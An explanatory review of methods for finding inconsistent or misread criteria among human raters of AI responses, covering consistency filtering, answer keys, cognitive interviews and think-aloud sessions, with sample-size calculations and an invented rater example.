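They first looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI responses. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person (a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is the maximum), and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. In their main result, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but a robustness check at the same similarity cutoff gave about 55% of 43,933 pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

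The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which one person had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

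These labels depend on the researchers' own judgment of whether the content gave anyone a reason to hold a preference. They also cover only inconsistent ratings, so a person who misread the scale and gave the same score twice would not have been in the sample.

The second dataset came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity cutoff to 0.70, which gave seven pairs of prompts and 673 comparisons. In 240 of these (35.7%), a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

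One researcher judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four one prompt was more harmful. For the equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For the other pairs, the scores reversed the researcher's ordering by more than 15 points in 7.9% of comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the large gaps as constructed preferences and the reversals as non-attitudes, but concede that a reversal could reflect values they don't understand. The raters were told to use their own values and judgment, so they had no reason to share the researcher's view of which prompt was worse.

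### What happens when a team removes inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how the harm labels would change if a team dropped its inconsistent raters. They used a different measure for this, the variance of a person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected in a random set of that person's scores. The half of raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

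They report that removing the high-ratio raters flips the majority verdict between harmful and harmless on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. In simulated panels of five raters, with a score of 50 as the dividing line, verdicts changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the low-ratio half voted, and on 11 when only the high-ratio half voted. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two experiments.

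Either figure shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters understood the question better. Li and colleagues selected prompts that range from benign to plainly harmful, so a careful rater could reasonably give varied scores within a theme. A rater who took "harmful" to mean "mentions a dangerous subject" might score every prompt about self-harm highly, get a low ratio and pass the filter, and the scores alone cannot rule this out.

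Repeating items has the same limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues write that consistency checks cannot detect raters who interpret a criterion differently but apply their interpretation steadily. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can give highly consistent responses because they reflect "genuine preferences, just about a different construct than intended". The researchers recommend finding such raters through interviews and statistical tests such as differential item functioning, which compares how different groups respond to the same item. These methods belong to the most expensive of their three proposed packages of checks, which adds at least 50% to the cost of annotation. The cheapest package, which repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's items, adds 5% to 10% and cannot find a steady misreading.

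In the invented example, filtering by test-retest consistency would at best leave the misreaders' share at 30%. It could raise that share, because the intended reading requires judging whether a repair will work, which is arguably harder than judging which response contains more information. If a team dropped 20 of its 100 raters for inconsistency, and all 20 held the intended reading, the misreaders' share would rise to 37.5%.

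Removing raters who often disagree with their colleagues is more likely to work. If raters made no slips, a rater with the intended reading would agree with a randomly chosen colleague 95.5% of the time, and a misreader 89.5%. But this works only because the misreaders are a minority. If 70% of raters misread the instruction, the figures would swap, and the team would remove the raters who understood it.

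Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their wider argument. One is that a richer statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater, could absorb the inconsistencies. They reply that a missing preference and a faulty instrument need different remedies, which extra parameters do not supply. Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings. They reply that some errors lean in one direction, as the harm scores suggest. This point applies even more strongly to a shared misreading, which averaging cannot remove. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content.

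They concede that full testing is expensive, but think a small set of repeated items would still be informative. They also accept that human feedback may become less important as developers turn to automatic rewards, though they consider it still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They acknowledge that it is still unknown how common these problems are across RLHF data, how they affect finished models, and whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model.

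### Answer keys and attention checks

Some teams mix in items whose correct answers they have already decided, and remove raters who get too many wrong. Unlike agreement statistics, this method compares raters' answers with the designers' standard, so it can expose a misreading that all the raters share, but only if the intended and unintended readings favour different responses on those items.

Suppose a team draws ten key items at random from ordinary pairs. The two readings conflict on 15% of such pairs, so a misreader who makes no other mistakes will get 1.5 items wrong on average. There is a 20% chance that the readings conflict on none of the ten, which gives the misreader a perfect score. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, 82% of misreaders would pass.

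Many answer keys would do worse than this, because teams have good reasons to choose clear-cut items. Ghafouri and colleagues, for instance, suggest measuring raters' normal variability on cases where any attentive person should agree, such as an obviously off-topic response. Such a response neither solves the problem nor informs the user, so raters would reject it under either reading. Two of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about answer keys in general, saying that a key will systematically miss problems if it does not represent the concept the team wants to measure.

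Passing an attention check is even weaker evidence that raters understand an instruction as intended. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how similar AI responses are, included pairs of identical responses as a check. Raters gave these the top similarity score in 31 of 32 judgments. On the ordinary pairs, their overall similarity scores correlated at only 0.47 with one another. The raters were clearly paying attention, but identical texts are similar in every sense, so the check could not show whether they had the same idea of similarity.

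If a team uses its raters' majority choice as the answer key, a shared misreading becomes part of the key, and a rater who understood the instruction will fail. Designers can avoid this by answering the key items themselves. They would still need to include pairs on which the readings conflict, and such pairs are hard to choose on purpose unless the designers already suspect what the other reading might be.

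## Cognitive interviews: asking raters what the criteria mean to them

An answer key reveals a misreading only if the designers already suspect it, and cognitive interviews can show them what to suspect. An interviewer sits with one rater, watches them judge a few pairs, and asks how they understood the instruction and reached their choices. Survey researchers developed the method in the 1980s and measured its accuracy on survey questions, not preference pairs.

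### Preparing the interviews

Before the interviews, the designers write down the intended reading, for example "the more helpful response is the one that does more to solve the user's problem". The interviewer later compares this text with what raters describe. Writing it may also reveal that two designers disagree. In University of Michigan guidelines for survey researchers, Cibelli Hibben and de Jong likewise advise teams to define each question's objective before planning the interviews.

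The interviewees should resemble the people who will do the rating. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong recommend a small, varied sample and put less weight on statistical representativeness. For a rating project, that could mean new and experienced raters, native and non-native speakers, and people from each vendor. In *The Serendiptionnaire*, Binst and Smets (2026) took this approach to develop a questionnaire on serendipity, the experience of finding something unexpectedly good in a feed such as Instagram or Spotify. They interviewed 27 people, nine in each of three rounds, who varied in age, education, country of birth and English proficiency.

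A team that interviews only articulate raters could hear 15 clear explanations of the intended reading and miss the raters who interpret the criteria differently. Teams may be tempted to choose articulate raters anyway. *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (Blair and Conrad, 2011) cites an earlier study in which more educated respondents gave more useful accounts of their thinking.

General guidance is to conduct 5 to 15 interviews per round. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong suggest allowing about an hour per interview, with no more than three a day for each interviewer, and running at least two rounds of at least a week each. A team that buys its ratings in weekly batches would therefore have to start at least two weeks before the first batch.

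Raters should see the real instructions on the real screen, with pairs like those they will judge at work. In the invented example, the two readings favour different responses on 15% of ordinary pairs, so there is a 38% chance that a misreader would choose correctly on all six of six random pairs if the reading were the only source of error. An interview can still expose the misreading because raters also give reasons. For example, a rater might pick the right response "because it lists more options". Pairs that differ in several ways at once, such as length, accuracy and tone, can expose more readings.

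People tend to think harder in an interview than they otherwise would. Raters may read instructions carefully in front of an interviewer but skip them at work, so interviews are a poor test of whether raters read the guidelines. Binst and Smets found that many participants ignored the questionnaire's introduction even with a researcher sitting beside them.

### Choosing the questions

The follow-up questions in a cognitive interview are called probes. In a 2007 review of the practice, Beatty and Willis sorted probes into four categories, based on when the interviewer composes them and what prompts the interviewer to ask them. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong use the same categories. The examples in the table apply these categories to rating.

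| | Composed before the interview | Composed during the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether or not the rater shows difficulty | Anticipated: "What does 'more helpful' mean to you here?" | Spontaneous: "Would your choice change if the user were a beginner?" |
| Asked in response to something the rater did or said | Conditional: "You took some time over that one. Can you tell me why?" | Emergent: "You called B 'safer'. Safer in what way?" |

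Scripted questions keep interviewers consistent and help those with little experience, while improvised ones let a skilled interviewer follow up on a surprise. For misread criteria, the choice between the table's two rows, asking every rater or waiting for signs of trouble, matters more. Interviewers who wait are less likely to invent problems, but they may miss what Cibelli Hibben and de Jong call a "silent misinterpretation". Ana, who takes "helpful" to mean "informative", has no difficulty with the spreadsheet pair, so interviewers would have to ask every rater about the criterion to find readings like hers.

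Interviewers also need to word their probes carefully. "Was that difficult or easy?" is better than "Was that difficult?", which invites a complaint. Asking raters to put the instruction into their own words can expose an odd reading, but some people understand an instruction and still paraphrase it badly. Others may just repeat it ("I choose the one that helps more"), which doesn't show how they interpret it.

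People often give unreliable answers when asked why they hold an attitude, because they don't fully know what it is based on. Raters may have the same trouble explaining why they preferred one response to another, so it is useful to ask them what they thought the instruction meant as well as "Why did you choose B?".

Probes can also work differently across languages. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a study in which asking people to criticise the wording of a letter worked well with Spanish and Russian speakers but less well with Chinese and Korean speakers. Questions about a person's own answer seem to work better across languages, which is useful to a team whose raters live in several countries.

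Asking a rater about "helpful" after the first pair may make them think about the word more than usual on every later pair, but if the interviewer waits until the end, the rater may have forgotten their reasoning. A reasonable compromise is to let the rater judge a few pairs without interruption and then go back over them.

### A protocol for the word "helpful"

The following session for the invented example would take about an hour.

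1. The interviewer explains that the team is testing its instructions, not the rater, and that the answers will not affect pay or future work. A rater who fears losing work has a reason to recite the guidelines.
2. The rater reads the instructions as they normally would and judges three pairs without interruption, including the one about the broken spreadsheet formula.
3. The interviewer returns to each pair and asks: "What made you choose this one?", "What did you take 'more helpful' to be asking you here?" and "What would the other response have needed for you to choose it?"
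4. The interviewer asks about the criterion in general: "How would you explain this instruction to a new rater?" and "Can you describe a good response that isn't very helpful?"
5. The rater judges three new pairs. The interviewer notes whether the choices fit the meaning that the rater has described.
6. Only then does the interviewer read out the intended meaning and ask: "Is that how you understood it? Would you change any of your choices?"

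Suppose Ana picks response B, the long explanation of spreadsheet errors, over response A, which supplies the missing bracket. The interviewer asks why, and she says, "It covers a lot more. The other one only deals with one thing." This could be a passing remark about length, so the interviewer asks what she thought "more helpful" meant. "Which one tells the person more," says Ana. The interviewer then asks what would have made her choose A. "More detail. It could have gone through the other errors you might get."

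By now the unintended reading is clear, and the interviewer has not mentioned information, solutions or the user's problem. A question such as "Did you think about whether the response solved the problem?" would have suggested the intended reading. Ana may have noticed that A fixed the formula but thought it irrelevant, in which case she could truthfully have said yes. When the interviewer finally reads out the intended meaning, Ana says she would switch to A.

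The same questions would separate Ana from the other three raters who picked B. Ben, who clicked without reading, could not say what A would have needed, because he doesn't know what it contained. Chloe, who has never used a spreadsheet, would probably admit to guessing. Dev would state the intended meaning correctly but argue that an assistant should teach people to fix their own formulas, and he would keep his choice after step 6.

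Vignettes, which are short descriptions of an invented case, are another way to test whether people can apply a written rule. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a study of census instructions in which people read about Maria, a housekeeper who lives with her employers during the week and with her husband and children at weekends. The instructions required listing her with her employers, but people answered correctly only 36% of the time. A rating team could describe two responses in a sentence each and ask raters which one its guidelines favour.

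### From recordings to a new instruction

Interviewers should record each session, with the rater's consent, so that others can check their conclusions against what the rater said. They also write a summary for each question, ideally before the next interview, so that they don't confuse one rater's remarks with another's.

The team then compares the summaries and codes them by sorting what raters said into categories it can count. Binst and Smets transcribed their interviews and coded them with categories from an existing checklist, the Question Appraisal System, such as "vague" and "technical terms". They added codes for problems and interpretations that the checklist did not cover. A team studying how raters interpret "helpful" could record each rater's interpretation in the rater's own words, whether it matches the intended one, and which remark or choice supports that judgment.

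Suppose 4 of 12 raters describe a reading similar to Ana's. The designers might change "choose the more helpful response" to "choose the response that does more to solve the user's problem; extra information counts only if the user needs it for that". They should test the new wording on different raters, because the first group has already heard the intended meaning. A second round also shows whether the revision has caused new confusion, such as what to do when a user has no problem and just wants to chat.

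Binst and Smets documented several repairs of this kind:

- Some people did not understand "hidden gem", so the researchers added an explanation in brackets, which helped.
- One woman took "outside my typical preferences" to mean content that she would rather not see. The researchers changed it to "different from my typical preferences".
- An item about the past could refer to a person's own life, to history or to posts they had already seen. The researchers replaced it with "something that feels nostalgic to me".
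- People disagreed about how "sparked my interest" differs from "stimulated my curiosity". The researchers left both phrases alone, because either interpretation fitted what they wanted to measure.

One misunderstanding persisted through all three rounds. When people judged whether they had come across something unintentionally, some thought about the whole session, in which they had sought entertainment and found it, while others thought about a particular video they hadn't been looking for. Binst and Smets advise future users of the questionnaire to specify whether they mean the session or a particular video.

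The third and last round of interviews prompted two of the repairs, to the items on preferences and nostalgia. Nobody tested the replacements in a further round, so the evidence that people understand them is weaker than the evidence against the old versions.

### Describing readings and repairing wording

Binst and Smets used the reparative approach, in which a team looks for interpretations that differ from the one it intended and rewrites the question until they disappear. In the descriptive approach, the interviewer tries to learn what a question captures, without assuming that any interpretation is a defect. The interviewer uses broader probes ("Tell me more about that") and asks how people's own experience shaped their answers. Many projects use elements of both approaches.

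A team that wants raters to apply its own standard should revise the instruction's wording. A team that wants to learn what the public considers helpful should instead describe how raters interpret the instruction, because rewriting it until everyone agreed would remove the differences the team wants to study.

Even a team with a firm standard may benefit from starting with a few open, descriptive interviews. Designers cannot write a probe for a reading they have not yet imagined, such as "helpful" meaning "informative". The interviews could produce a list of readings to examine more closely in later rounds.

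### How many interviews it takes

Blair and Conrad derived a formula for the chance of finding a problem. Suppose a fraction p of raters hold an unintended reading, and interviewers notice it in a fraction d of the interviews in which it occurs. A single interview exposes the reading with probability dp and misses it with probability 1 − dp. If the interviews are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − dp)ⁿ. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore:

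P = 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of interviews needed for a chosen P:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − dp)

In the invented example, p is 0.30. If interviewers notice the reading half the time, ten interviews have an 80% chance of exposing it, and 19 have a 95% chance. If only 5% of raters held the reading, ten interviews would have a 22% chance, and the team would need 119 for a 95% chance. The table gives the number of interviews needed for a 95% chance at several values of p and d.

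| Raters with the unintended reading | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| 30% | 49 | 19 | 11 |
| 5% | 299 | 119 | 74 |

Interviews are most useful when all the raters share the same misreading. Measures of agreement and consistency look perfect in that case, but five competent interviews would probably expose the problem.

The formula assumes that the team picks interviewees at random and that one interview does not influence the next. Interviewers who expect to find nothing may repeatedly overlook the same evidence, which would raise the number of interviews needed. Researchers also cannot measure p and d separately, because they know only about the problems they detect. Blair and Conrad therefore chose illustrative values of d from 0.4 to 0.9. Their work does not show what d would be for raters' misreadings.

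The figure of 119 is less alarming given how few choices are affected. If 5% of raters hold a reading that matters on 15% of pairs, and all raters do equal amounts of work, 0.75% of choices will conflict with the designers' meaning. Blair and Conrad similarly distinguish how often a problem occurs from how much it distorts answers.

Some teams are also small enough to interview everyone. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If 5% of them, or two people, held the reading and interviewers noticed it half the time, interviewing all 40 would have a 75% chance of exposing it. The team could then improve its chances only through better interviews or repeat interviews.

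### Why silent misreadings are hard to notice

Much depends on d, and Blair and Conrad give a reason to expect it to be low for misread criteria. People who don't understand a question tend to get stuck, which an interviewer can see or hear, but people who misunderstand it leave less evidence because they answer believing they have understood.

Conrad's slides on cognitive interviewing give an example of a respondent who notices the difficulty in a question. Asked whether they had more than one job last week, the respondent mentions babysitting for two families and asks whether that is one job or two. (The survey counted it as one job with two employers.) Someone who silently counted two jobs would just have said yes, and the interviewer would have had nothing to follow up.

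Ana is in the silent group because "more helpful" seems clear to her. Blair and Conrad suggest that specific questions about wording may uncover misunderstood words more easily than a general request to think aloud.

Interviews about rating have an advantage over interviews about questionnaires: the same criterion comes up with every pair, so the interviewer has several chances to notice how the rater reads it. If each pair had a 15% chance of revealing Ana's reading, six pairs would have a 62% chance of revealing it at least once. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the pairs as independent, and an interviewer who misses the point of one explanation may well miss it in the next.

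### An experiment with 90 interviews

Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size. They took 60 questions from established surveys and damaged the wording of each so it would cause at least one problem. Ten interviewers, who did not know about the damage, each conducted nine interviews with members of the public around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They asked people to think aloud and followed up with probes they had scripted themselves. Two coders working together identified 210 distinct problems.

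The researchers treated the 90 interviews as a pool and repeatedly drew random samples from it, with 90 samples at each size. This showed how many of the 210 problems a smaller study would have found:

| Interviews in the sample | Problems found on average | Share of all 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 22% |
| 15 | 94 | 45% |
| 20 | about 105 | about half |
| 50 | about 170 | about 80% |

Larger samples continued to reveal new problems, but the number of distinct problems per interview fell from 9.3 in samples of five to 3.4 in samples of 50. With five interviews, more than 70% of the problems had at most a one-in-four chance of appearing.

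Small samples found a larger share of the high-impact problems than of the others. Three experts had rated impact by how often each problem would occur in a real survey and how badly it would distort answers. But about a fifth of the high-impact problems had less than a 50% chance of appearing in a sample of 25, and the sample had to reach 75 before every high-impact problem had a better than 75% chance. The experts' impact scores had an average correlation of only 0.23, so the boundary between serious and minor problems is imprecise.

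The study probably overstates how many interviews a rating team needs. Its questionnaire had 60 deliberately faulty questions, which left little time for each, whereas an interview about one criterion can spend an hour on a single word. The count of 210 problems also includes everything the coders identified, whether or not it was a real problem. The coders worked together, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently. If some of the rarest problems were misjudgments, it didn't matter that a small sample missed them.

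### Willis's case for small samples

Gordon Willis, who wrote a standard textbook on cognitive interviewing, agrees that more interviews are better up to a point but thinks small samples are often enough. Blair, Conrad and two colleagues set out his reasons and answered each one in *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), an earlier report on the same 90 interviews. Blair and Conrad returned to the argument in 2011.

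Willis points out that interviewers judge whether a question is faulty without counting the interviews in which it went wrong or estimating how common the problem is. Blair and Conrad accept this, but reply that a problem's prevalence still determines how many interviews a team must hold before finding it.

He also argues that one interview can be enough to establish a finding. Once designers hear Ana's explanation, for example, they can see for themselves that the instruction permits her reading. But nobody knows in advance whether the decisive interview will be the fifth or the fiftieth.

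Finally, Willis thinks that careful selection can make up for small numbers. If designers suspect that non-native speakers will have trouble, they can interview some. Blair and Conrad ask how many non-native speakers would be enough. Selection also works only when designers can guess who will misread the question, and they would have no reason to suspect Ana.

Cibelli Hibben and de Jong prefer a few careful interviews to 50 hurried ones. The formula supports them up to a point. Ten interviews with d = 0.8 have a 94% chance of detecting a reading that 30% of raters hold, while 20 interviews with d = 0.3 have an 85% chance. Ten or 15 good interviews should catch a reading that a third or more of the raters hold, but they may miss a rarer one.

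### How far to trust the findings

Interviewers also report problems that may not exist, and the sample-size formula accounts only for problems they miss. Conrad and Blair (2004), in *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, compared two styles of interviewing on a questionnaire with 49 questions. Four experienced interviewers, three of them with doctorates, worked as they normally did. Four less experienced interviewers were trained for two days in a restricted style, asking a follow-up question only when the respondent showed a possible sign of trouble, such as a long silence or a changed answer. Each interviewer interviewed five people, and four coders later listened to all 40 recordings.

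The experienced interviewers reported 1.5 times as many problems as the restricted group. Without an independent way to establish which problems were real, Conrad and Blair could not say whether the experienced group had found more real problems or raised more false alarms. They could, however, measure whether an interviewer and a coder who heard the same answer agreed that it revealed a problem:

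| Cohen's kappa, interviewer and coder | Conventional style | Restricted style |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a problem? | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| If both said yes, what type was it? | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The overall kappa for whether a problem existed was only 0.31. The difference between the styles was statistically significant for whether a problem existed but not for the type of problem. The coders also disagreed with one another. On average, at least one coder found a problem 0.42 times per question, but at least two found the same problem only 0.09 times per question. Requiring a second coder to confirm each problem would therefore have removed nearly four-fifths of them.

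The transcripts suggest an explanation. The experienced interviewers asked 4.2 times as many follow-up questions as the restricted group, and 36% of their follow-ups, compared with 5% of the restricted group's, were about what a term meant when it had caused no visible difficulty. One asked what "just a family matter" meant in a question about how the police treat domestic violence, although the respondent had shown no sign of misunderstanding it. People can understand a phrase well enough to answer a question and still struggle to define it, so listeners may disagree about whether a clumsy definition reveals a problem.

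Besides style, the two groups differed in experience and education, either of which could account for the gap. Conrad and Blair couldn't define the conventional style precisely enough to teach it to novices, and they thought experienced interviewers could not simply unlearn their habits.

Conrad and Blair's later study, *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews* (2009), again found low agreement about individual answers. As before, interviewers who probed only what respondents had reported uncovered fewer but more reliable problems. Interviewers of either kind were prone to false alarms when they asked about something the respondent hadn't raised. Conrad and Blair defined a false alarm as a problem that the interviewer saw and most of the judges did not.

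A team looking for silent misreadings has to ask raters about meaning without waiting for signs of trouble, which is when interviewers' conclusions proved least reliable. But some of those conclusions may have been right, because the study would have counted a false alarm if an interviewer correctly recognised a subtle misreading that most of the judges missed.

A rating team can reduce the risk by comparing what raters say with what they do. If Ana says that "helpful" means "informative" and then picks the more informative response in two new pairs where the two readings favor different responses, her definition was probably not just a clumsy answer to an unexpected question. However, she may have picked those responses to match the explanation she had just given.

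The team can also have two people code the recordings independently, and rely more on patterns across interviews than on any one remark. In the 2009 study, judges who disagreed about individual answers still reached fairly consistent conclusions about which questions most needed revision. This suggests that interviews are better for finding out whether a word like "helpful" causes trouble than for identifying which raters misunderstood the instruction.

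Separate studies of the same questionnaire can also produce different findings. Blair and Conrad cite several studies that found the method's reliability to be "not especially high", including DeMaio and Landreth (2004), which compared independent teams testing one questionnaire. A second team might therefore find problems with a rating instruction that the first missed, and small samples could be part of the reason.

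The best evidence that interviews uncover real problems comes from comparisons with actual surveys. Willis and Schechter (1997) used cognitive interviews to predict which of five survey questions would cause problems in the field. They gave the original wording to one sample and a revised wording to another, and compared the answers. The results confirmed the predictions for four questions and, in part, for the fifth. Blair and Conrad cite two more studies, from 2004 and 2007, in which problems found in small sets of interviews also occurred in later surveys.

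The test covered only five questions, and Conrad and Blair note that a successful revision may be due as much to the skill of the person who rewrote the question as to the interviews. This kind of test also could not reveal problems that the interviewers had missed. A rating team could run a similar comparison by first writing down the pairs on which it expects the two groups' choices to differ, then giving half its raters the old instruction and the rest the new one.

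## Think-aloud sessions: listening to raters while they judge

A rater who defines "helpful" one way in an interview may apply a different definition when choosing between responses. In a think-aloud session, raters say whatever comes to mind while they judge real pairs of responses, and the team notes which features they mention before each choice. Psychologists developed the method to study how people solve problems, such as those in chess and physics. Researchers who study writing tests later used it to learn how people score essays.

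### Running a session

Few people are used to talking while they think, so a session starts with practice on something unrelated. In *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving*, participants spent three minutes doing multiplication problems aloud. The experimenter asked them not to filter their thoughts or do any extra thinking: "Just say whatever it is you are naturally thinking." Arithmetic is a good warm-up for raters too, because if they practised on a preference pair and got feedback, they might learn which remarks the listener wants to hear.

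The rater then reads the instructions and judges pairs on the normal screen, while the listener stays almost silent. When the rater stops talking for more than a few seconds, the listener gives a neutral reminder. *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* (Wolfe, 2005) describes sessions with 36 essay raters in which interviewers said things like "remember to verbalize your thinking". Asking "Why do you prefer that one?" would not be neutral, because the rater may not have had a reason in mind.

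Afterwards, the team transcribes the recording, splits it into single thoughts and codes each one by topic. In Wolfe's example transcript, the rater first remarks that the essay has no paragraphs (coded as organisation), then that "conscience" is misspelled (mechanics). The rater then compares the writer to a bratty nephew, which is a personal reaction rather than a judgment of quality.

Two experienced essay scorers coded Wolfe's transcripts, and both coded a third of the material. Their kappas ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, far higher than in Conrad and Blair's study of cognitive interviews. Sorting remarks by topic is probably easier than diagnosing a misunderstanding.

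For preference data, coders would record which feature the rater mentioned, which response the remark was about, whether it was favourable, and whether it came before or after the choice. Timing matters because remarks made after a choice may only justify it. Even a small study produces a lot of text. In *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, Lumley (2002) recorded four raters scoring 24 short texts, and each rater's transcript was between 10,350 and 17,500 words long.

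### The criterion a rater states and the one a rater uses

Suppose a fifth rater, Ella, judges the spreadsheet pair, in which only response A repairs the formula. Ella has read the guidelines. If an interviewer asked her what "more helpful" means, she would give the intended reading, solving the user's problem. Her think-aloud transcript might look like this:

| What Ella says | Code |
|---|---|
| "Okay, their formula's giving an error." | Reads the prompt |
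| "A says there's a bracket missing and puts it in." | Describes A, no evaluation |
| "B goes through all the errors. There's loads in here." | Amount of information, favours B |
| "A doesn't really tell you much." | Amount of information, counts against A |
| "So, B." | Choice |
| "It'd help them more with their problem." | Solving the problem, favours B, after the choice |

Ella noticed that A fixes the formula, so she did not overlook the facts. But before she chose, all her evaluative comments were about the amount of information, and she mentioned the official criterion only afterward. She already knows the definition, so repeating it would do little good. She might learn more from seeing which response the designers would have picked and why.

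One transcript is weak evidence, since Ella may have weighed the repair without saying so. The evidence would be stronger if she talked about quantity on pair after pair. As in an interview, her remarks could reveal her reading of the instruction even on pairs where both readings favour the same response.

### Which thoughts people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out a theory of when such remarks are trustworthy. They argue that people can report what they are paying attention to, because they hold it briefly in short-term memory, but not a process that never reaches their attention. Conrad, Blair and Tracy, in *Verbal Reports Are Data!*, give the example of a visitor lost in Paris who could describe finding the Eiffel Tower on a map and planning a route to the Louvre, but not how they recognised the tower.

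Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report, according to what the speaker has to do before talking:

- Level 1: the speaker voices a thought that is already in words, such as "missing bracket".
- Level 2: the speaker first has to put something into words, such as a visual impression of a crowded page.
- Level 3: the speaker has to select certain thoughts, or work out something they were not attending to, such as the reasons for a choice.

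Ericsson and Simon hold that speaking affects thinking only when the instructions require information the person would not otherwise attend to. Raters who just say what they are thinking should therefore make their usual choices, but raters who have to explain each choice may choose differently.

The theory also explains why it matters when a rater speaks. Right after judging a pair, the rater may still remember what they were thinking. After 50 pairs, the rater no longer remembers each choice separately, and when asked "How did you decide?" tends to give a general account that may be based more on their idea of the job than on memory. Practice makes this worse, because a task becomes automatic with repetition and leaves raters with fewer thoughts to report.

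Specific remarks are better evidence than general ones. Ericsson and Simon point out that when people say they used subgoals to solve a problem, this proves little, since they could say so without remembering any. Naming a particular subgoal that fits their solution is stronger evidence that they used it. A rater who says "I check whether it solves the problem" could be repeating the guidelines, but one who says "that bracket closes the IF, so it'll work now" has almost certainly checked the repair.

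Recalling thoughts afterwards has the advantage of not disturbing the choice itself. A team worried that talking might affect raters' choices could let them judge each pair silently at their usual speed, then describe their thoughts right after each one.

### Do people know why they chose?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) doubted that people can observe how they reach a judgment. They proposed that people often explain a choice by consulting a theory about what would plausibly cause it.

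Some of their evidence came from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task, then repeated the task with more shocks. Some were given a good reason to continue and others a flimsy one. Those given the flimsy reason learned better the second time and reacted less physically, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people changed their opinion after writing an essay against it, then reported that they had held the new opinion all along.

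Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can correctly explain their judgments when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. A missing bracket meets both conditions. A friendly tone is a less plausible reason for calling a response helpful, so a rater swayed by tone might credit the content instead.

Ericsson and Simon replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never attended to, which forced them to guess. With this reply they defended running commentary but largely conceded the criticism of "why" questions. Even if every remark in a transcript is accurate, the transcript can still omit the influence that settled the choice.

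More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their own choices than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation per person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such participants the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

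Other people who saw all of a participant's choices guessed the participant's weights less accurately than the participant reported them. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's view that correct explanations come only from plausible theories. It also suggests that a team could learn something by asking raters afterwards what they gave weight to. But the attributes in these studies were named and varied separately, whereas raters have to find the relevant features in two passages of prose. A rater may never have thought of "amount of information" and "solves the problem" as separate attributes.

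### Whether talking changes the choice

In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies that compared people who thought aloud with people who worked silently. According to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a 2019 review, they found no effect on performance when people only voiced their current thoughts, but better performance when people also had to explain their thinking. Ericsson and Simon had predicted this pattern.

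If thinking aloud improves raters' performance, the session may not show a team how raters apply its instructions at work. For example, explaining a choice may prompt Ella to reconsider what the user needed, so she picks A in the session but goes back to picking B at work.

Thinking aloud can also affect performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is zero. Conrad and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Russo, Johnson and Stephens in which thinking aloud made people less accurate at mental arithmetic and more accurate at a gambling task. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, using a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while a silent group solved 53% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group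 also took about 6% longer. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people approached them.

These tasks have right answers, or at least better and worse ones. A study of taste gives more reason for concern. Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked people to rate brands of strawberry jam, and half of them first wrote down reasons for their preferences. Conrad and colleagues report that the people who only rated the jams agreed closely with experts, while those who also gave reasons showed little agreement. One explanation is that people who must give reasons favour whatever is easiest to defend in words.

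Wilson and Schooler's participants wrote explanations, so the result does not contradict the findings on plain thinking aloud. But Conrad and colleagues suspect that speaking could also interfere with forming an opinion, especially one based on emotions or preferences that are hard to put into words.

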